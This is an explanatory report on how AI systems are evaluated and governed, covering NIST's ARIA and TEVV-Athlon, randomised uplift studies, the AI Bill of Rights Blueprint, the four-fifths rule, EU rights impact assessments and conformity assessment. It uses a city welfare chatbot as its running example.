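Before a city can apply limits like these, it has to decide what it is testing. The model is the trained program that turns an input into an output. The system is the model plus everything the supplier has built around it, such as instructions, filters, a database and a website. The setting is the people who use the system, why they use it and what they do with its answers. Most benchmarks for language models test only the model.

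Suppose the model behind the welfare chatbot answers correctly whenever it has the right rules, but the supplier connects it to a database of last year's rules. The chatbot will turn away families who qualify, even though nothing is wrong with the model. A harmful model can also be part of a harmless system. Suppose another model will tell anyone who asks how to commit benefit fraud, but the city uses it only to sort letters into 12 categories, and the software discards any output other than a category name. The model would do badly on a safety benchmark, but nobody could use the letter sorter to learn how to commit fraud.

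The setting can matter just as much. An experienced caseworker who uses the chatbot to look up a rule will notice many of its wrong refusals, while a parent using it at home will probably believe them.

Firms do not always test the systems they build on other companies' models. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) argues that most people who can run expert tests on a large scale work for AI labs, and that application developers may trust the underlying model to be safe enough. A good benchmark score for the model could reinforce that trust. According to ExecutiveGov, NIST's draft AI 800-2 acknowledges that automated benchmarks work less well when people are part of what is being evaluated.

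### ARIA

NIST's Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme pairs people with AI applications in staged situations and studies the results. NIST's *ARIA Program Companion Document* contrasts this direct observation with approaches that rely on predictions. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) reports that five organisations submitted seven applications for the pilot.

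The applications did mundane jobs that stood in for riskier ones. In the TV Spoilers scenario, a chatbot had to discuss a series without revealing the plot, as another chatbot might have to protect private or dangerous information. In Meal Planner, the application had to respect a user's diet, which stood in for avoiding risks of personalisation such as harmful bias. In Pathfinder, the application gave travel advice, and the risk was that it would confidently state falsehoods. An application could also fail by withholding harmless information, for example by refusing to discuss television at all.

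NIST tested the applications in three ways:

- In model testing, each application received a short fixed list of prompts. The eight for Meal Planner included a request for hamburgers and hot dogs suitable for somebody with coeliac disease.
- In red teaming, people tried to make the applications break their rules, for example by getting driving directions from San Diego to Honolulu. Any adult living in the United States could enrol, and 457 did, according to Kennedy and colleagues.
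- In field testing, people used the applications for purposes of their own, such as planning a trip, and then filled in a questionnaire. It covered how accurate the information seemed, whether they trusted the application and whether they would cook the meal or take the trip.

Seven annotators then made 1,582 judgements about 508 of the conversations. Even simple rules proved hard to apply. In 741 judgements on whether an application had broken a rule, they answered yes 185 times and no 445 times, and could not decide 111 times.

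NIST combined the judgements and questionnaires in a "measurement tree". The lowest level holds scores for single questions, and each higher level summarises the one below, so a reader can trace a bad overall score back to its cause. The pilot's trees covered one of NIST's seven trustworthiness characteristics, validity and reliability. NIST (2025) published three examples, scored from 0 to 10, where higher means more risk:

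| | Pathfinder application | TV Spoilers application | Meal Planner application |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| – annotators' judgements | 3.06 | 3.58 | 3.56 |
| – testers' own opinions | 1.67 | 5.00 | 2.03 |
| Overall | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |

The overall score in each column is the worst of the three test scores. If NIST had averaged them, the Meal Planner application would have scored 4.2. Taking the worst score is more cautious, but here it makes the overall result depend entirely on eight prompts.

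The Pathfinder application looked nearly perfect on its fixed prompts but clearly worse when people used it. The Meal Planner application did worst on the fixed prompts, perhaps because they included awkward requests that ordinary users seldom make. Testers who used Meal Planner saw less risk than the annotators who read their conversations, while testers who used the TV Spoilers application saw more risk than the annotators did. A benchmark with an answer key would not have shown these differences of opinion, which matter because people act on what they believe about an answer.

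Some of the scores are probably too crude to use. On one question about content quality, the three applications scored 7.41, 7.42 and 7.42 in field testing, and 4.69 each in red teaming. Three applications doing different jobs are unlikely to be that similar, and NIST had only 65 annotations for the whole category. After the testing ended, NIST also decided which questions measured validity. In future rounds it may decide this while designing the test, and it wants to add weights and estimates of uncertainty.

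ARIA is also labour-intensive and slower than a benchmark, which can produce results for a new model within hours. The red teaming took place in September and October 2024, and the report came out in November 2025.

NIST warns against comparing the three columns in the table, since each covers a different application and task. In *Branching Out* (2025), Greenberg, Hall and colleagues worked out when measurement trees can be ranked. The trees must have the same structure and the same rules for combining scores, and one application must do at least as well as the other at every point. Suppose one meal planner has risk scores of 2, 3 and 3 on the three kinds of test, and another has 3, 4 and 3. The first ranks higher if it also does at least as well on all the more detailed scores. But if its field-testing score were 5, neither would rank above the other until somebody decided how much weight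 to give field testing. For now, Greenberg and colleagues consider the trees better suited to describing one system than to ranking several.

NIST does not intend ARIA as a certification scheme, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*. Later versions would let agencies and industries adapt the scores to their own risk tolerance. In September 2026, NIST published a planning manual for people who want to run ARIA-style evaluations.

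### The TEVV-Athlon

NIST chose ARIA's scenarios and questions itself, but its draft *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (AI 200-2, August 2026) leaves these choices to the organisation using the AI system. The organisation builds an assessment from "Events" and "Tools", which produce data on "Blocks" related to what it wants to measure. For the welfare chatbot, an Event could be an afternoon when residents try it at a library, a Tool could be the questionnaire they fill in, and a Block could be how well they understood the answers.

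*NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist* (Marks, 2026) lists the draft's four stages. The city could go through them as follows.

1. **Articulate and organize.** The city states its objective and plans the evaluation around it. "Find out whether the chatbot is accurate" would lead to another set of imaginary households. "Find out whether eligible families who use the chatbot go on to apply" requires real people.
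2. **Define and construct.** The city decides what counts as evidence and builds the assessment. It might count a resident as having understood the answer if she can explain afterwards which form she needs. It would then recruit residents whose eligibility caseworkers have already checked, including some who read little English.
3. **Apply and measure.** Residents use the chatbot, and staff collect the conversations and questionnaires. Suppose 40 of the residents are eligible. The chatbot correctly tells 39 of them that they qualify, but only 29 understand that they need to apply.
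4. **Synthesize and interrogate.** The city combines the results and examines what they support. A benchmark would have given the chatbot 97.5% for these residents, but it helped only 72.5% of them. The remedy is probably clearer wording, not a better model. The city should also note that people who come to a library on a weekday afternoon may differ from those who work then.

Marks, a consultant on technology risk, likes the draft because it contains no list of tests that every system must pass. In his experience, organisations become good at proving that they completed an assessment without showing that they assessed the right risk. He expects auditors and executives to push for a standard version, and fears that people would then aim for acceptable scores and forget why the measurements were chosen. The draft discusses this danger as Goodhart's law and recommends combining several methods.

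He is right that people can use a checklist instead of thinking, but flexibility can help a company avoid an unwelcome result. A supplier could make politeness its objective, test for it thoroughly and report a successful TEVV-Athlon. Marks suggests that readers find out why the evaluators chose their measurements and what they left untested. The city can insist on answers from a supplier that wants its business, but a resident usually can't.

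The framework also shifts much of the work of designing a test from NIST to its users. A large bank already employs people who can define what a test should measure and recruit a suitable sample. A small town may have one person who buys all its software, and would have to hire a consultant or copy another town's assessment. NIST has asked whether the draft is practical and whether it overlooks some kinds of evaluation, so the method may still change.

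A city can compare two chatbots fairly if it puts both through the same Events. Comparisons between cities are much less reliable. If another city uses a different questionnaire and reports that 80% of its residents understood the chatbot, its chatbot may be better, but its questions may also be easier or its benefits simpler to explain.

### Uplift studies

ARIA's testers all used AI, so their results cannot show how well they would have done without it. In an uplift study, researchers compare a group that has AI help to a group that does not. The most reliable design is a randomised trial, in which chance determines who gets the AI. Any differences in ability and motivation between the groups are then due to chance, so a large enough difference in their results is evidence that the AI caused it.

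NIST's draft on such studies, SP 2400-801 from CAISSI, is still out for comment, so evaluators do not yet have a settled American guideline. They do have a detailed example in biology. Leading models outperform experts on some biology benchmarks, which led to fears that they could help a beginner make a dangerous virus. But knowing the right answer is different from being able to carry out the work, and *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) reports a small pilot study based on that distinction.

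*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger trial with 153 people, mostly undergraduates with very little laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. The other 76 had the internet but no AI. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, everyone worked alone on five tasks that together represented the process of making a virus.

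The researchers took several precautions against bias. They registered the main outcome, completing three core tasks, before the participants started. They wrote their analysis code before they learned who had been in which group. Staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them. All participants had the same four hours of training in using language models before the random assignment.

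Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Dividing the first rate by the second gives a risk ratio of 0.79, where 1 would mean no effect. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with anything from AI reducing the success rate by about three-quarters to AI multiplying it by about two and a half.

This result is weak evidence that AI made no difference. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, and experts and skilled forecasters surveyed separately had predicted 12% and 27%. Nearly everyone failed, which left few successes to compare. If AI had doubled the odds of success, raising the rate from 6.6% to about 12%, a trial of this size would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the effect.

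Other results suggest a modest benefit. The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks, though none of these differences was statistically significant among all participants. It also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. The researchers pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4 (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62). They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, so it deserves less weight than the outcome they registered in advance.

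The trial also produced evidence about why good benchmark scores did not lead to much practical help. People in the AI group sent an average of 23 prompts a day, yet both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. The models often recommended the wrong materials for one of the tasks. Experts write benchmark questions in technical language, but a beginner may not know what to ask or may fail to recognise a wrong answer. The participants may also have lacked skill in using the models; for example, 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image. If so, the trial underestimates what better-trained beginners could have achieved.

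Such a trial is expensive. Participants attended an average of 37 four-hour sessions, for a total of more than 22,000 paid hours, and the staff and laboratory added to the cost. OpenAI released GPT-5 during the trial, and the paper came out six months after the trial ended. The models from the start of the trial, such as o3 and Claude Opus 4, are now several generations old. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst risk from the most advanced models.

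Evaluators are also finding it harder to recruit a control group that works without AI. In early 2025 the evaluator METR found that AI tools made experienced programmers about 20% slower. In August of that year it began a larger experiment with newer tools. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that a growing number of programmers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. The people who gain most from AI have the most reason to refuse, so the study probably underestimated the benefit. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have changed who signed up. Some participants ran several AI agents at once, so METR could no longer reliably measure how long each task took.

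Uplift studies are a poor way to compare AI systems with each other. The people in the biology trial could switch freely between three companies' models, so the result can't be attributed to any one model. A trial comparing two models would need a separate group for each. If one model raised the success rate to 12% and the other to 18%, each group would need about 550 people to give the trial the conventional 80% chance of detecting the difference. Comparing results from separate trials is cheaper, but the participants, the tasks and the help available online may all differ.

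### What tailored tests do to comparability

A fair objection to tailored evaluations is that they give up the comparability that standards exist to provide. A regulator with reports from 40 suppliers, each based on a different test, could not tell which product was the most dangerous. A town that cannot afford its own evaluation would learn little from its neighbour's. A supplier with 40 customers might have to go through 40 assessments, and would be tempted to publicise the best result.

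The objection matters less to a buyer with a shortlist. The city needs to know which of two chatbots will help its own residents more, and it can give both the same tailored test. It can't use the results to compare them with other chatbots, but it never planned to buy those.

A test can also make models easy to compare and still be irrelevant to how they will be used. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) describes NIST's AI Technology Evaluation, which grades every model on the same exclusive data. No users take part, so a hospital would still have to find out whether its doctors notice when the model is wrong.

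Standards bodies could standardise how evaluators design and report a test while leaving its content open, as medicine has done for decades. Hong and colleagues followed CONSORT, a set of rules for reporting randomised trials, including how researchers assigned people to groups and how many dropped out. These details help readers judge how far to trust a trial, whether of a drug or a chatbot. NIST's proposed TEVV standard would take a similar approach. This would make reports easier to compare, but the regulator with 40 of them would still have no common score.

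Organizations that want a common score must share part of the test. Greenberg and colleagues note that two measurement trees with different structures could in theory be compared on a branch they share. For example, twenty cities could agree on 500 imaginary households and one questionnaire for residents, and each could add tests for its own benefits and languages. The shared part would let a small town use a larger city's results, and would make it harder for a supplier to choose only flattering measurements.

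The cities would have to keep the 500 households secret and replace some of them every year so that suppliers could not tune their chatbots to those households. The cities would also need funding to test a few chatbots on both the old and new sets, so that results stayed comparable over time.

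## The AI Bill of Rights blueprint and other rights-based approaches

If twenty cities shared a test, they would learn how often each of their chatbots wrongly turns families away. A family that gets a wrong answer needs other things, such as an explanation and a person who can correct the mistake. Several governments have tried to write down what such a family should be able to expect.

The best-known American attempt is the White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022). The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the president, published it in October 2022 after a year of public consultation. It covers any automated system that could meaningfully affect people's rights, opportunities or access to critical services, whether or not the system uses AI. A spreadsheet that ranks applicants for public housing would count. The Blueprint has five principles:

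1. **Safe and effective systems.** People should have protection from systems that are unsafe or do not work.
2. **Algorithmic discrimination protections.** Systems should not contribute to unjustified differences in treatment or impact based on race, sex, age, disability or another legally protected trait.
3. **Data privacy.** Systems should collect only the data they strictly need, and people should have a say in how others use their data.
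4. **Notice and explanation.** People should know that a system is in use, and how and why it contributed to an outcome that affects them.
5. **Human alternatives, consideration and fallback.** People should be able to opt out in favour of a human, where appropriate, and quickly reach somebody who can fix a problem.

Most of the document is a technical companion. For each principle, it describes real cases of harm, practical steps for developers and users, and laws or practices that already help. According to the White House's *From Principles to Practice*, OSTP meant these steps as a starting point for technical standards in particular sectors.

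The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key Actions to Advance Tech Accountability* (2022) presented the principles as protections "to which everyone in America should be entitled", but a disclaimer at the front of the Blueprint states that it is non-binding, is not government policy and creates no legal right. Some of the protections, such as the ban on discrimination in hiring, were already law, and others would have needed new legislation.

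OSTP cited NIST's work as an example of how to put the principles into practice. It listed the AI RMF, then in draft, under safe and effective systems, and a NIST publication on bias under algorithmic discrimination. Nelson (2023), then a senior OSTP official, said in *Remarks for Dr. Alondra Nelson at the Launch* that OSTP and NIST also advised each other, and she called the Blueprint and the AI RMF "complementary frameworks".

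### What federal agencies did with it

A year after the Blueprint was published, researchers found few signs that it had changed what the government did. Lage, Pruitt and Arnold (2024), in *Who Followed the Blueprint?*, searched the public records of 15 federal departments. Only five mentioned the Blueprint by name. Twelve had done work that fitted at least one principle, but much of it had begun earlier or responded to executive orders, which departments have to obey. Lage and colleagues acknowledge that officials who followed the Blueprint had no particular reason to cite it, so the search could have missed some of its influence.

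The Blueprint's clearest influence came just after the period Lage and colleagues studied. In October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which called for minimum practices for federal uses of AI that affect rights or safety and named the Blueprint and the AI RMF as the sources of those practices. Lage and colleagues count the order among the later documents that drew attention away from the Blueprint. The resulting memorandum, M-24-10 of March 2024, required agencies to look for and reduce discrimination by AI that affected people's rights, tell people about adverse decisions, give them access to human review, and let them opt out where practicable. Agencies had until December 2024 to comply, obtain an extension or waiver, or stop using the AI.

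President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. M-25-21, which replaced M-24-10 in April 2025, kept several of the protections for "high-impact" AI, including testing before use, impact assessments, monitoring and a chance to appeal to a human. It dropped the opt-out and the separate duty to assess effects on equity. Neither memorandum covered private companies' own use of AI. The Blueprint is now on an archive site, labeled as historical material.

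### What matches the AI RMF and what does not

NIST compared the two documents in a short table, NIST's *Crosswalk*. It dates from 26 January 2023, the day the AI RMF came out, according to NIST's *Crosswalk Documents*, and still carries the label "Draft for Comment". Four of the five principles have a fairly close match:

| Blueprint principle | Closest AI RMF characteristic |
|---|---|
| Safe and effective systems | Safe; valid and reliable |
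| Algorithmic discrimination protections | Fair, with harmful bias managed |
| Data privacy | Privacy-enhanced |
| Notice and explanation | Explainable and interpretable |
| Human alternatives, consideration and fallback | None |

Security, accountability and transparency are not principles in the Blueprint, so for these NIST matched individual terms from its text.

Even the close matches are imperfect. A city could rank housing applicants with a simple, fully explainable formula and still give them no notice that the formula exists. NIST warns that a crosswalk on its list does not imply that either document fully covers the other.

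The gap in the last row exists because the AI RMF characteristics describe a system, while the fifth principle concerns what people can do without it. The White House's *Human Alternatives, Consideration, and Fallback* gives the example of Colorado, where applicants for unemployment benefits needed a smartphone to verify their identity and had no readily available human alternative. Such a check could be accurate, secure and private for everyone who used it and still exclude people without a smartphone. The AI RMF partly fills the gap elsewhere, since its outcomes include ways for users to report problems and appeal, but they do not include a right to refuse the system from the start.

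### Weighing harms and limiting trades

Under a risk framework, organisations weigh harms against benefits. NIST wants them to balance the trustworthiness characteristics according to how they will use a system, and to compare the remaining risk with what they will tolerate. A right limits what an organisation may trade away, even for a larger benefit to others.

Suppose a city uses a program to cut off benefits for households that no longer seem to qualify. The program wrongly cuts off 50 families a year, and each loses $3,000, or $150,000 in total. A caseworker could prevent these errors by reviewing every case first, but the reviews would cost $200,000. On cost alone, the city should skip the reviews. But if families have a right to a review, the city must pay for the reviews or stop using the program.

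The best argument for weighing harms against gains is that mistakes happen however a benefits office is run. A rule that nobody may ever wrongly lose a benefit would exclude caseworkers as well as the program. The $200,000 might also do more good if spent elsewhere, such as on helping 100 eligible families who have never applied. The city cannot determine from a list of rights which of these groups to help first, and rejecting a system because it sometimes fails can harm the people it would have served.

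Defenders of rights can reply that the savings and the losses go to different people. The 50 families did not agree to lose their rent money so that the city could balance its budget, and the city benefits from a decision in which it weighs its own savings against their losses. The calculation also tends to omit harms that nobody has measured. And a family with a right to a review can contest its own case without gathering statistics on the other 49.

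American courts use both kinds of reasoning. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that officials must offer welfare recipients a hearing before cutting off their benefits. Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, it held that officials could cut off disability benefits without a full hearing first. The Court told judges to weigh the person's interest, the risk of error, the likely value of extra safeguards and the government's interest, including cost. A program's measured error rate could therefore help determine how much protection the Constitution requires.

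The two documents also differ less than their titles suggest. OSTP wanted protections to be proportionate to the possible harm and accepted exceptions to balance competing public interests. NIST describes the AI RMF as "rights-preserving".

Nelson's view that the two documents complement each other is therefore reasonable. A right can establish that no family loses its benefits without a review, and measurement can show whether the reviews happen and which errors to fix first. But both documents were voluntary for companies, so a company could choose its own risk tolerance and which rights to respect. The combination is much stronger where a law makes the right enforceable.

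### What test could show that each principle is met

Principles are hard to turn into tests. Di Scala and colleagues note that developers had trouble relating the EU's data protection law to technical choices, and expect similar problems with the AI Act. One difficulty is that a single component can help with one principle and harm another. In their example, a recommender system might behave more consistently but worsen bias by relying too much on popular items.

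The principle of **safe and effective systems** is the easiest to test. OSTP wanted developers to test a system in conditions close to its actual use, and to ensure that throughout its life it performs at least as well as the existing procedure, which is often a human one. This minimum is a kind of pass mark, which the AI RMF lacks, but it can be too lenient. If caseworkers wrongly turn away 20% of eligible families, a chatbot that wrongly turns away 19% passes.

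To show why independent testing matters, the companion also cites a sepsis prediction program that hundreds of American hospitals used. An independent study found that the program performed worse than its designer had claimed and wore staff out with false alarms. OSTP therefore wanted outside evaluators to have access that a company could not withdraw without a good reason.

Testing for **algorithmic discrimination** requires comparing groups. The companion recommends a broad set of measures, which may conflict when groups have different base rates. It also recommends checking for proxies, inputs that closely track a protected trait, as a postcode can track race. These tests can find a difference in outcomes, but the principle prohibits only unjustified differences. OSTP wanted organisations to justify in writing any continued use of a system with a disparity, and to compare several models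 and choose the one with the least adverse impact. Under the AI RMF's fairness outcome, documenting the disparity could be enough.

**Data privacy** includes many separate protections. A tester could request the deletion of 100 records and check a month later whether they were still in the database, or compare the data a form collects with the data the program uses. Some protections are closer to bans. OSTP opposed continuous surveillance in schools, workplaces or housing where it is likely to limit people's rights or opportunities. An inspector can check whether a landlord has installed such a system, but high accuracy would not make it acceptable.

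**Notice and explanation** need at least two tests. The city could interview 200 people whose claims it had refused and count how many knew a program was involved, could give the reason for the refusal and knew how to appeal. It would also have to check whether the stated reason was true, because a clear explanation may not match what the program did.

**Human alternatives** are easier to measure than they might seem. The companion calls for reports on average and maximum waiting times, who chooses the human option, how much extra work it takes and how often people have to ask again. The maximum matters because an average can hide long waits. If a human reviewer takes one day to answer each of 90 requests and 60 days to answer each of ten others, the average wait is 6.9 days, even though ten families have waited two months.

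The reviewer also needs the power to change the result. In one of OSTP's cases, a patient was denied pain relief because a hospital's software mixed up her medication history with her dog's. She tracked down the cause, but the doctors were afraid to override the system. Counting how many patients reached a doctor would have recorded this case as a success. A better test would submit known errors and check whether a human corrected them, reversed the consequences and stopped the system from repeating them.

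None of these tests can determine when an opt-out is "appropriate" or a disparity is justified. Nelson (2022) made a similar point about NIST's draft in an earlier speech, *Remarks of Dr. Alondra Nelson at the AI Risk Management Framework Workshop*, noting that some characteristics of a system involve human judgement that "cannot be reduced to a single threshold or metric".

### The four-fifths rule

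American employment guidelines contain a numerical threshold for discrimination. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law against job discrimination, and three other agencies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures in 1978. Under the guidelines, agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of "adverse impact" if it is less than four-fifths of the rate for the group with the highest rate.

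Suppose a screening program selects 50% of the men who apply and 35% of the women. The ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's is 0.35/0.50 = 0.70, which is below 0.80 and therefore a sign of possible discrimination, but not proof. As the National Law Review explains, adverse-impact analysis is a statistical method for measuring whether outcomes differ, not a separate legal theory of discrimination.

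The difference could be due to chance. If 20 men and 20 women applied, these rates mean the program selected ten men and seven women. Drawing 17 names at random would produce a gap of at least three about half the time. With 200 men and 200 women, the same rates mean 100 men and 70 women, and a random draw would produce a gap of at least 30 only about three times in 1,000.

A test with unequal results can still be lawful if the employer shows that it measures something the job requires, such as the ability to lift heavy boxes in a warehouse, unless the employer refuses an equally effective alternative that excludes fewer women. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, says in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that the key question for AI screening tools is whether they "actually" measure what the job requires. This is close to asking about their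 construct validity.

A ratio above 0.80 does not prove fairness either. If a program selects 50% of 5,000 men and 45% of 5,000 women, the ratio is 0.90, but chance alone would almost never produce a gap that large. The guidelines allow agencies to treat smaller differences as adverse impact if they are significant both statistically and in practice.

The rule also works poorly for rare errors. In its first test, the welfare chatbot wrongly turned away 7.5% of eligible Spanish speakers and 0.6% of other eligible households. It answered 92.5% and 99.4% correctly, a ratio of 0.93, so it would pass easily even though Spanish speakers were 12 times as likely to be wrongly refused.

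### The rule's uncertain federal status

The guidelines are mainly a tool for enforcing disparate impact law, under which a practice that looks neutral can be illegal because it excludes more members of one group without good reason. In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281 to reduce the federal government's use of this kind of liability. According to *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), an annual review by the law firm Seyfarth Shaw, the order makes it difficult for the EEOC to investigate hiring technology that discriminates unintentionally.

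On 9 June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which gives legal advice to the executive branch, concluded that the guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of the Civil Rights Act. The Justice Department argues that the guidelines pressured employers to discriminate by race. An employer can raise its ratio from 0.70 to 0.80 by improving its test or by favouring applicants from the group with the lower rate.

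Former leaders of the EEOC reject the opinion. According to the law firm Husch Blackwell, they argue that the Supreme Court has applied the disparate-impact provisions for many years without finding a conflict with the Constitution, and that the opinion relies heavily on a concurrence by Justice Scalia that no other justice joined.

The EEOC plans to rescind its part of the guidelines. The National Law Review reported that the government expected a final rule in November 2026, to take effect in January 2027. It also reported that other agencies could keep applying their own versions. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the plan had gone to the White House for review. No final rule appears to have come out by early December.

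Workers could still sue after the change, because Congress wrote disparate-impact liability into the Civil Rights Act in 1991 and an agency cannot repeal it. Constangy's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) makes this point to employers, and experts quoted in Maurer's *Disparate Impact Shift Puts HR in a Compliance ‘Gray Area’* (2026) advise them to keep analysing their results. The four-fifths rule will probably remain in use as a warning sign even if the EEOC drops it.

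However, federal officials will have less data for spotting problems. In July 2026 the EEOC (2026) proposed to end six types of workforce report. On 8 December it voted 2–1 to end the yearly reports in which large companies list their workers by race, ethnicity, sex and job category, according to NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026). The commission used those reports to look for signs of discrimination, although nobody could calculate selection rates from them because they did not show who had applied.

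### What civil rights groups asked of NIST

Disparate impact was also one of the main subjects of the *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which 18 organisations signed in March 2026. The National Fair Housing Alliance, the first signatory, had tried out NIST's draft guide, AI 800-2, by testing several language models' home recommendations for "steering", which means directing buyers towards or away from neighbourhoods because of their race.

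The alliance concluded that the most important decisions come at the start, when evaluators choose what to measure. A team that did not set out to look for discrimination could miss it even if it followed every later step correctly. Existing benchmarks were little help because they were not designed to detect steering or other discrimination by location.

The groups wanted NIST to make two kinds of test part of any evaluation in high-stakes fields such as housing, lending and employment. In a test for disparate treatment, an evaluator changes only the protected trait, for example by giving a model the same budget and wishes for a Black family and a white family and comparing the neighbourhoods it recommends. In a test for disparate impact, the evaluator compares outcomes across groups even when nobody has mentioned race.

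They also asked NIST to:

- treat discriminatory outputs as a form of worst-case behaviour that evaluators must assess;
- recommend separate results for each protected group, human oversight and monitoring after launch;
- bring legal and compliance staff into the design of evaluations;
- advise evaluators on what to do when they find harm; and
- support public benchmarks for high-stakes fields, including tests for patterns that resemble historical redlining (the refusal of loans in minority neighbourhoods).

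Some of the requests come from experience. When staff at the alliance read the raw answers, they found invented information and faulty prompts that the automatic scoring had missed. They also worried that a provider might retire the model they used as a judge, which would break the evaluation, so the groups want evaluators to plan for a replacement.

The letter gives no figures from the housing test, so it is weak evidence of how often models steer buyers. Several requests use words such as "require" and "mandatory", which do not fit a voluntary guide. NIST could more easily recommend the tests and explain when evaluators need them. The treatment test seems the most likely to survive, because the administration objects to liability for unequal outcomes, not to the ban on treating people differently by race.

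### Rights impact assessments in Europe

Article 27 of the EU's AI Act combines the two kinds of reasoning by requiring a fundamental rights impact assessment before the first use of certain high-risk systems. The requirement applies to public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance. A city that wanted to use a program to decide who qualifies for benefits would have to describe how and how often it would use the program, whom the program could affect, and how it might harm them. The city would also have to plan for human oversight and complaints, and send the results of the assessment to a supervisory authority.

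The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, adopted HUDERIA in November 2024. HUDERIA is a voluntary method for assessing the risks and impacts of AI systems on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Assessors first study the context to decide how much scrutiny a system needs, and involve the people it could affect. They then rate each possible harm by its scale, scope, reversibility and probability, and plan how to prevent or remedy it.

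A city using HUDERIA could set different priorities than it would by adding up losses. Suppose a chatbot gives 20,000 people the wrong office hours, costing them $10 each, and wrongly refuses 50 families $3,000 each. The wrong hours cost more in total, $200,000 against $150,000. But an assessor would probably deal with the refusals first, because a wasted journey is a minor harm, while a family that loses its home may not get it back even if the city later pays.

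The EU assessment has more legal force, while HUDERIA offers more practical guidance. Neither sets an error rate at which a city must abandon a system. Both rely heavily on organisations to assess their own plans, although under the EU procedure an outside authority at least receives the results.

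## When meeting a standard or passing a test counts as compliance

A right or legal requirement is only useful if someone can determine whether a particular system complies with it. Conformity assessment means showing that a product, process or organisation meets stated requirements. Its credibility depends largely on who does the checking.

In a self-assessment, a company checks itself. In an audit, somebody systematically compares records and practices with set criteria. The auditor may be an employee, a customer or an outside firm. Certification is a written statement by an independent body that a company or product meets the requirements. Accreditation is confirmation by an authority, usually one per country, that a certification body is competent. ISO writes standards but does not issue certificates, so a supplier that advertises itself as "ISO certified" should be able to name the body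 that certified it and the authority that accredited that body.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate attests

ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems, lists 38 controls under nine objectives, according to Dhiman. A certificate typically lasts three years, with yearly audits to check that the company has kept up its procedures.

Suppose the supplier of the welfare chatbot has such a certificate. The auditor will have confirmed that the supplier assesses risks, assigns responsibility for them and studies possible effects on people where these could be serious. The auditor may also have asked for the latest accuracy test and the minutes of the meeting about it. The supplier could still pass if the test showed that the chatbot turns away 10% of eligible households and managers recorded their reasons for accepting this. As Dhiman explains, the standard leaves the definition of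 unacceptable risk to the context, contracts or the law.

A buyer should also read the scope on the certificate, because a company can certify one division and leave out the one that makes the product. The supplier may replace the underlying model several times in three years. The annual audits would show whether the supplier has a procedure for such changes, but the city would have to test each new version to find out how it behaves.

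### The European route

The EU's AI Act gives standards their most developed legal role. Providers of high-risk systems must meet requirements on risk management, data, documentation, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. They must also complete a conformity assessment before selling a system.

Providers of most stand-alone high-risk systems, including programs that decide who qualifies for public benefits, check their own systems against the EU AI Act, sign a declaration and attach the CE mark. Biometric systems, such as face recognition, are the main exception. Their providers need an outside assessor, known as a notified body, unless they have fully applied the relevant harmonised standards.

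A harmonised standard is a European standard written at the Commission's request. CEN and CENELEC draft and publish it, and the Commission then reviews whether it accurately reflects the law. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a standard that passes this review goes into the EU's Official Journal and gives a "presumption of conformity". Authorities must presume that a provider who follows the standard meets the legal requirements it covers, unless they can prove otherwise. A provider can instead show compliance in another way, which usually means more work and more legal risk.

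The presumption would be particularly valuable for accuracy, because the Act requires only an "appropriate" level. Article 15 requires providers to state the system's accuracy and the metrics they used in the instructions for use. It also requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, in cooperation with specialist measurement bodies, but the Act does not specify a benchmark. A provider that states "93% accurate" and the metric in its instructions has made the required declaration, but an authority could still find that 93% is too low.

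### Late standards and postponed dates

The Commission asked for the standards in May 2023, before the Act was final. According to a Council of the EU timeline, the deadline was originally April 2025 and was later moved to August 2026, when the high-risk requirements were due to take effect. Even if the committees had met the second deadline, companies would have had almost no time to apply the standards.

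In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC therefore took what they called an exceptional and temporary measure, which let them publish a draft without the usual final vote if it did well in the enquiry, the vote open to all national members. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that comments from the enquiry would then go into the next version. This saves months, but if an equality body found a serious gap in a draft, companies might use the standard before the gap was corrected.

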